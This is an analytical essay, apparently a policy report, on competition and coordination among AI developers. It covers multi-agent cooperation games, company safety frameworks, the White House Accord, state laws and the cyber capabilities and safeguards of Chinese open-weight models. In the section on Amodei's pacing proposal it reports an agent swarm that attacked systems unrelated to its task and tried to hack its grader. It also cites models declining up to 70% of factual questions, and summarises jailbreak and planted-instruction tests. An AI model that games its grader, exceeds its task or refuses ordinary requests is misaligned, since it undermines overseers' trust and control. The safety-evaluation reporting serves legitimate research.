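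Reputation did surprisingly badly, and showing the models more information, including how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, lowered the average further, to 23%. The models often wrote that they were unsure what a new partner intended, and they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record.

Contracts and mediation worked best, but contracts need someone to enforce the payments, and mediation needs someone to carry out the delegated choice. Nobody can reliably do either between the United States and China. Repeating the game needs no enforcer, and it brought a mixed group of models a little over halfway to full cooperation.

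Agents also gained unequally from contracts. Gemini 3 Flash, without a reasoning step, earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%, with a wide margin of error. Two owners who agreed to the same rules could therefore earn very different payoffs because they had chosen different agents.

### One cooperative agent among four others

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models by putting Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and three Chinese open-weight models (from DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM) in the same simulated world. Each model controlled one agent that scored points by eating apples. The agents could not talk to one another and saw only their surroundings, but they kept notes from one trial to the next.

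In one game, apples grew only while a river was clean enough, and cleaning it took time away from eating. In a mixed group of models, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped. The mixed group ate more apples than any group of five copies of one model, except five Claudes. The models that cleaned least gained the most, and Claude earned far less than it did among its own copies.

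In the other game, an eaten apple grew back only if others still hung nearby, so a stripped orchard stayed bare. Five Claudes made their orchard last longest and averaged 13.5 points each, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. This advantage disappeared in the mixed group. Claude wrote in its notes that "Apples held back mostly go to others", and it stopped holding apples back. The orchard was bare as early as in groups without Claude.

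One agent could keep the river clean because it didn't matter who did the work, but saving the orchard required restraint from everyone. AI safety has tasks of both kinds. A developer that publishes a better safety test helps its rivals even if they contribute nothing, but a developer that delays a dangerous model achieves little if four others release theirs. This suggests that rivals will find it easier to share safety research than to slow down together.

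Punishing only the cheater is also harder in a group. With two players, one can do it by refusing to cooperate, but stripping the orchard hurts all five. The agents could use a beam to send a target back to the start for a while, but Claude noted that using it on the worst offender once or twice had changed nothing. Even the five Claudes exhausted their orchard in every trial, and they became less cooperative with experience. From the third trial on, nearly all of them concluded that holding back was not worthwhile.

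The evidence is limited to three maps per game, with one agent per model. Claude was the only one of the five models to behave this way, so the results don't show what two or three restrained agents could have achieved together.

### What shared protocols can do

Agents from different developers increasingly use shared technical standards. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in 2024, gives models a standard way to connect to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, lets agents describe what they can do, hand over tasks and return results. A protocol like Agent2Agent removes one cause of miscoordination, because agents can hardly divide up a job if they cannot exchange messages.

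Exchanging messages is often not enough for AI agents to work together well. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested 11 models from seven providers alone, in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. Each agent in a pair saw only part of the problem. The pairs did worse than the best that a model could achieve alone. They lost information in conversation, for example when an agent didn't ask what its partner knew or didn't use what it had learned. *ToMAS* (2026) likewise notes that agents often fail to combine what they know even after receiving each other's messages.

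Researchers disagree about how much better prompts can help. *The Collaboration Tax* found that simple changes to the prompt repaired much of the damage. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises an earlier study of seven systems for running groups of agents. That study traced about 37% of failures to misunderstandings between agents and concluded that better prompts or protocols would not be enough. It used older models, so some of these failures may since have become rarer.

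Agents can also fail to help each other when they have nothing to lose by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), groups of ten identical agents worked on tasks where sharing had no downside for them. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, and the smaller o3-mini reached 50%. Across eight models from 2025, general ability did not predict cooperation, although eight is too few to rule out a link.

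A message format doesn't resolve conflict, because it doesn't change what anyone gains by cheating. To change that, a protocol would have to support the kinds of rule that Tewolde and colleagues tested, such as a reliable record of past behaviour or an enforced contract. Records are less dependable for AI agents, because an owner can replace the model and keep the name. In Affonso's tests, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6% of the time, so an agent's partners would have had no warning of the drop if its owner had switched from the first to the second. Easier communication could also make collusion easier.

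### From small games to companies and states

These experiments are fairly direct evidence about AI agents, because companies use the same models that played the games. But a model's behaviour may not carry over from one task to another. GPT-5 Nano was the most cautious model in the race and the least cooperative of the 25 in Affonso's games. In the race, it may have reacted to the word "safe" or to the risk of losing its winnings. Either way, a government could not infer from one test how an agent would behave in a negotiation.

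It is much harder to generalize from Prolific users to companies and states. With a prize of only £2, we can't tell whether people would become more careful or more reckless if the stakes were enormous. Companies and governments also decide through boards, ministries and lawyers, which may slow the quick tit-for-tat seen in the race. And the players saw every move their rival made, whereas a laboratory often learns of a competitor's shortcuts late or never.

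Because only winners can suffer a setback, a player can do better by losing the race. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays unsafe. A player who does the same for nine rounds ties and can expect about 7 points. A player who starts with one safe step and then plays unsafe finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points for certain. Losing would not protect a player from a catastrophe that harmed everyone.

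None of the experiments gives one player control over something the other needs, such as chips, so they cannot show whether having different leaders in different domains would restrain a race. They best support a more modest lesson for developers, that people tend to match the choices they see others make, whether those are shortcuts or safe choices. Companies' safety rules offer a better test of whether this holds when billions of dollars are at stake, because the dates when rivals tightened or loosened them are public.

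## Company safety frameworks and the White House Accord

A safety framework is a company's published rules for which safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. For example, if a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the developer promises to block requests for that help and protect the model's weights from theft before releasing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written a framework that includes a provision for what happens if a competitor is less careful.

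### What the frameworks say about rivals

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote in the announcement, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that such a release had happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer, a condition meant to prevent a race to the bottom.

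Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It recommends the safeguards to the whole industry, arguing that they protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. It warns that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. OpenAI can use its clause only in response to a particular rival's release, whereas Google could invoke its own simply because the rest of the industry has not adopted the safeguards.

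Anthropic has changed its position the most. In 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards. By 2025 Anthropic had added a footnote saying "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, drops the general promise to pause and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to *Time* magazine, the company still promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral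 commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The leader in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues behaves similarly, taking as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. Because the leading American laboratories are so close in the race, a promise that depends on being clearly ahead may rarely apply.

### Whether a rival's carelessness is a good reason

If a competitor has released a model that will help anyone build a biological weapon, an attacker will use that model, so a second company that keeps refusing the same requests prevents very little harm. The second company still bears the full commercial cost of its safeguards, because they also block some legitimate biologists, who may become customers of the less careful company. Over time, this restraint could allow the company that cares least about safety to take the lead.

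That argument works for misuse, because an attacker can pick the weakest model available. It is much less convincing for loss of control. If two companies each run a model that might escape supervision, the second adds its own danger, however reckless the first has been. If each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 19%. A clause that covers every kind of danger therefore permits more than the argument justifies. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

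The main objection to such clauses is that each company can cite the others to justify weakening its own safeguards. Read strictly, OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival rules out the simplest form of this, because two companies bound by that promise could not both be more protective than the other. But safeguards cannot all be measured on one scale. One company may have better filters against dangerous questions while the other protects its model weights better, and each may sincerely believe it is more careful. They could then take turns cutting back. A developer with no framework could also trigger these cuts.

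A clause that depends on what a rival is about to do, as Anthropic's did in 2025, might also lead a company to weaken its safeguards in response to a release that never comes. Laboratories keep their unreleased models private, so the company would often be guessing.

People in the race experiment by Domingos and Han tended to match a rival's last move, and the competitor clauses provide for similar behavior. Most of these clauses provide for matching a rival's lower standards. The exception is Anthropic's promise to keep up with competitors' safety efforts.

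### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for limits on the speed of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet. Less severe incidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that an Anthropic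 employee had quit over safety concerns days before the essay appeared.

By "pacing" Amodei means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps, not necessarily in this order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way.
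2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed immediately to the embedded evaluators, regardless of what its rivals did. It made no such commitment about speed, which Amodei leaves to the agreement among companies. Some forms of that agreement are legally difficult and would need government support.

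Gan's model suggests why a company might hesitate to slow down alone. If one of three racing laboratories cut its capability research from 50% of its computing power to 10%, the other two would cut theirs only to 46%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 68%. If all three cut to 10%, the probability would fall to 52%. The lone laboratory would give up most of its capability research for 30% of the risk reduction that a common rule would achieve.

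Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing. They also cite an open letter in which over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would need. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, what firms expect of each other decides the outcome when the danger is moderate, so these statements could help. But a company that secretly meant to race would also have reason to make them. The evaluators are probably the most important part of the plan because they could tell whether a company was keeping its word.

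Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei does want governments to make other companies accept evaluators, which partly answers this objection but does not settle who should set the pace. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead, so a common limit on speed suits it best.

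In November, Amodei (2026) took the proposal further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a federal law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier and set speed limits to stop full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

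He also thinks rivalry can raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy, such as a testing procedure. It seems less likely to persuade companies to go slower, because that requires a much larger sacrifice.

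Amodei still opposes halting AI development entirely, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The competitor clauses rest on the same reasoning about rival companies.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration chose audits over a limit on the pace of AI development. On 29 September 2026, the president and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's official term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

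When the White House named the companies again in December, it listed SpaceX instead of xAI. SpaceX had bought xAI in February 2026, so both names refer to the same AI developer and there are still six signatories. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them, although Amazon makes the best American open-weight model.

The Accord sets out four layers of controls and audits but gives no dates for them. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

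| Layer | What each company must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not hack other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
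| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes problems | Should aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The White House Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into laws or regulations over time. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters that it was "a start".

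The deadlines are useful because outsiders can check some of them. If a company has named no auditor by January, reporters and rivals will notice. The substance of the commitments is harder to check. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards have to be in place, and these standards are internal, so each company could be audited against rules it wrote itself. The White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting. And as Gan notes, the Accord does not require companies to publish the audit results. Without published results, a company cannot tell whether its rivals are keeping their promises, and that is when it might want to use its competitor clause.

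The layers do address a real weakness. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the Accord, an internal team and an outside auditor would both report to independent board members, making it harder for a few executives to suppress such a warning.

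### What audits could achieve without a speed limit

In Gan's model, the Accord does not slow the race, because every laboratory still gains as much from arriving early. Writing the four layers into law would not change this, because the law would not limit how fast each company moves. A voluntary pledge on speed would also fail in the model, because each company would do better by breaking it.

Audits could still lower the risk by making companies put more effort into safety. Gan tests this by raising the share of computing power that all three laboratories devote to safety research.

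| Share for safety research | Share for capability research when racing | Probability of catastrophe when racing | Probability under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Five times as much safety research lowers the risk by 21 percentage points. A common rule that delays the laboratories' arrival by at most a year lowers it more, to 47%, even if they keep the safety share at 5%.

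Gan assumes that half of learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns, so five times the computing power makes learning only about 60% faster. If returns were better, audits would look better too. In the bottom row, Gan also assumes that laboratories spend everything left over from safety on capability research and keep nothing for serving customers. Real companies need income from customers, so the model probably exaggerates how much they would speed up in response to better safety.

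Auditors' most useful job may be to catch dangerous systems before release, but the model does not cover whether they would succeed. They could also help prepare for a speed limit. Auditors already working inside every leading laboratory could report the kind of secret sprint that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The Accord's auditors would need a wider task to do this, because they check whether safety controls work, not how fast capabilities are advancing.

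The companies' promise to meet regularly and set safety standards could also conflict with competition law. Gan cites a law firm's warning about this and notes that US guidance calls for judging joint standards work case by case. Discussing tests and safeguards is legally safer than discussing prices or output. The legal risk of an agreement to develop more slowly falls somewhere between the two, which helps explain why Amodei wants the government involved.

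### Where rivals have already worked together

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results that August. Each relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could examine how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

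At the time, Anthropic had just cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety evaluations. The exchange survived the commercial dispute because the companies treated the two as separate matters, much as Max expects states to do with technical cooperation.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, provides a more regular channel. In March 2025 its members, who by then included Amazon and Meta, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Two large companies covered by this agreement later stayed out of the Accord. xAI, which the Accord covers, was not a member of the forum. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the members share.

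Both arrangements require little of the companies. A report of a flaw in a rival's model does not show anyone how to build a better one, and a company that withheld such a report would gain almost nothing. In the repeated games behind issue linkage, even impatient rivals can cooperate when the gain from cheating is this small. The worst likely outcome is embarrassment. A delayed release, by contrast, would lose a company revenue and perhaps its lead, and none of this cooperation has required one. The success of shared testing is therefore weak evidence that the same companies would slow down together.

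### What state law requires

Three American states have set legal minimums that do not depend on whether a company signs the Accord. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the Accord's first deadline. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that it will be the first state law to require annual independent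 audits, starting in 2028.

Under the Accord, companies must hire an auditor about a year before Illinois requires an audit. However, Illinois requires an audit every year and can enforce the requirement. The state laws should also reach large developers that stayed out of the Accord, but the laws are weak deterrents. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that New York's law covers, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. If dropping a safeguard brought a model to market even a few weeks earlier, the extra sales could easily exceed the fine. Bad publicity and the prospect of stricter rules may deter companies more than the fine does.

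Anthropic backed all three laws, but Amodei has since argued that transparency is no longer enough. He wants compulsory technical testing of frontier models and a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft.

California's law does not limit the pace of AI development and leaves the level of safeguards largely to the company. A developer must follow the framework it has published and can be fined if it does not. But a competitor clause is part of that framework, so a developer that lowers its safeguards under the clause may well be obeying the law. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. A company can still cite a careless rival as its reason, but it must do so publicly, so the rival can dispute the claim.

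## American closed models and Chinese open-weight models

The state laws barely apply to the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, had $105 million in revenue in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and at that rate would pass New York's $500 million threshold in 2028.

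Yet these companies' releases affect what American safeguards can achieve. A safeguard on a closed model keeps a dangerous capability from attackers only until someone publishes an open-weight model with the same capability, so the safeguard's value depends largely on how long that takes.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

In December 2026, Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. In October, Barry had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that covers only cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores 160 on this cyber index, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score 171. They advise caution because some scores come from only a few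 tests.

Part of the difference comes from when each lag was measured, since a lag grows every day until the next open release. Closed models passed 160 points in April, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, the lag was a little under five months, and by mid-October it was more than six. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind on its release day, so the cyber lag is still more than twice as long when both are measured at release.

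The rest probably comes from differences in the skills tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the cyber index as a combination of about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit development (turning a known software flaw into a working attack). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on this index (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). A general index combines such jumps with skills in which open-weight models have almost caught up. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, show how much the gap varies by skill.

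| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Exploit development | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

Scores on the first two tests are so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the models. Developers' own announcements have the same problem. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI suspects that this test is essentially saturated. Public test scores may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models if developers tune their models for those tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks,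 puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cyber tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. I would not put much weight on that extrapolation, since chip limits may slow Chinese developers and another jump like April's could restore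 the closed models' lead.

### How many people use them

The available figures on use are older than the latest models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American models made up 15.8%. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because one company may download a model many times through automated systems while another serves millions of people from a single copy.

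OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, offers a better view of actual use. OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz examined 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly use rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13% over the year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, so the share among all AI users is probably lower.

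Adoption also differs between countries. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with a free app as well as open weights, had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, notes that many users elsewhere still pay for the most capable closed model, and that use of open models is concentrated in a few models.

### What a release does to a safeguard

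The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, filter dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. When someone finds a way around a safeguard, the developer can repair it for all users at once. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights gives up these options permanently, because anyone can copy the model and run it on a private system. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, stays with the weights, but people who have them can often undo it easily.

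Filters on a closed model therefore give defenders time until an equally capable open-weight model appears, and the value of that time depends on how they use it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself, followed less than five months later.

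Suppose a new closed model can exploit a flaw in the systems of 10,000 organisations. Its developer blocks attackers and warns the organisations. Each month, a fifth of those still vulnerable repair their systems, so 10,000 × 0.8^t organisations remain vulnerable after t months.

| Lag before an equal open-weight model | Still vulnerable if repairs start at once | Still vulnerable if repairs start after two months |
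|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5,120 | 8,000 |
| 7 months | 2,097 | 3,277 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a slow start does so much harm when the lag is short. Two months of preparation use up most of a three-month lag but less than a third of a seven-month one. Small delays also help: if the open-weight developer extended a three-month lag by two weeks, 4,580 systems would remain vulnerable instead of 5,120.

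Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that, because of the progress of open models, governments can no longer limit powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. That is probably right for any single capability after a few months. But by then the closed developer usually has a stronger model, and its safeguards limit misuse of the capabilities that open models still lack. Safeguards on closed models also still hinder casual misuse, because a capable open model can be hard to run. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, although an attacker can rent a server.

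A release can also weaken American standards directly. If a Chinese company published the weights of a high-risk model, OpenAI might invoke the competitor clause in its framework and lower its own requirements.

### What safety tests have found

In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals). The American models tested for comparison complied with 8%. Agents running on DeepSeek's models were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted in their tasks.

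GLM-5.2 did better the following summer. CAISI gave it 30 cyber requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Public hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. But it refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks CAISI set it. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

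The nonprofit SaferAI got a worse result, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The two evaluations are compatible because CAISI's 30 requests were openly malicious, whereas a hacking task can look just like legitimate security work, and a competent attacker is unlikely to reveal a harmful purpose.

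The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its open release (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a simulated corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this is evidence of a threat to small, badly protected organisations, not to a well-defended bank.

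GLM-5.3 is more capable. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, so the comparison needs some caution, but Irregular, an independent security company, also found reasons for concern. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model, and repeatedly ignored instructions in other tests.

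CAISI tested the models' safeguards under different conditions. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may apply to its online service, and tested the American models with their companies' filters on. This is the right comparison for an attacker who downloads GLM-5.2, but it is less informative about Z.ai's ordinary customers. It also understates the danger from a skilled attacker, because CAISI tried only prompts and did not alter the model's weights to undo its refusal training.

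### What Chinese developers have promised and done

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was the first Chinese company to sign the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of voluntary commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. These included testing their models for dangers and being more open about safety.

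The release of GLM-5.3 is the best example so far of a Chinese developer changing its behaviour because of a dangerous capability. According to Axios, Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and it gave selected security partners access first. Baptista and Chen report that it also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and they quote an observer who calls China's risk management for open weights increasingly sophisticated.

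These measures were temporary, and Z.ai then released its weights under a licence that lets anyone alter them. By contrast, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement. In the example above, two weeks protected 540 of 5,120 organisations, which is worth having but is much less protection than the four extra months of a seven-month lag gave.

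Z.ai would lose users and attention if it delayed longer, and the delay would help only if other developers waited too. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and open weights. In the orchard game that Guo and colleagues gave to AI agents, one agent's restraint similarly achieved nothing while the others kept eating.

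### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

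OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and a year later it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from partners. Outsiders could not examine the underlying logs.

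DeepSeek had answered the earlier charge in September 2025, in material accompanying its paper in *Nature*. It said that it had trained the base model for R1 on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberate distillation, but acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Its statement covers only the models in that paper, so it does not rebut Anthropic's later accusation. Critics of the American companies said that these companies had themselves trained on books and websites without the owners' permission.

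Even if distillation took place, it could explain only part of Chinese progress. Z.ai was not among the three companies that Anthropic named in February. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers the simpler explanation that Z.ai is very good at its work, having built GLM models since 2021. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, a method that does not require another model's answers. Nobody has published a measurement of how much longer the lag would be without distillation.

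If Chinese models benefit greatly from distilling America's closed models, the two countries' leads would be less purely rival than they seem, because Chinese developers would lose a source of training data if the closed models disappeared. The safety problem would also be worse, because distillation can pass on a skill without the original model's filters. American companies can respond with identity checks and by hiding more of their models' reasoning, but both measures also hinder honest researchers.

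### The case for open release

Open weights let outsiders study a model without its developer's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it on its own servers, which would have been impossible with a closed model. Some safety research also needs direct access to the weights. However, Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data, so researchers may see how a model behaves without learning what in its training led to that behavior.

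Open-weight models also give their users more independence. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to a foreign company, and no supplier can change or withdraw the copy it uses. Mozilla gives the example of a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for a language with almost no commercial market. Governments worried about American laboratories cutting them off can keep using a model they have downloaded. Open weights also spread control over AI beyond a few companies, but unlike the immediate publication of all findings in Gan's model, they do not remove the incentive to race.

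Z.ai applies this argument to security, saying that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software need strong tools as much as the large organisations that received Mythos Preview. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices help these defenders, but they also help attackers, who may be able to act faster. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each.

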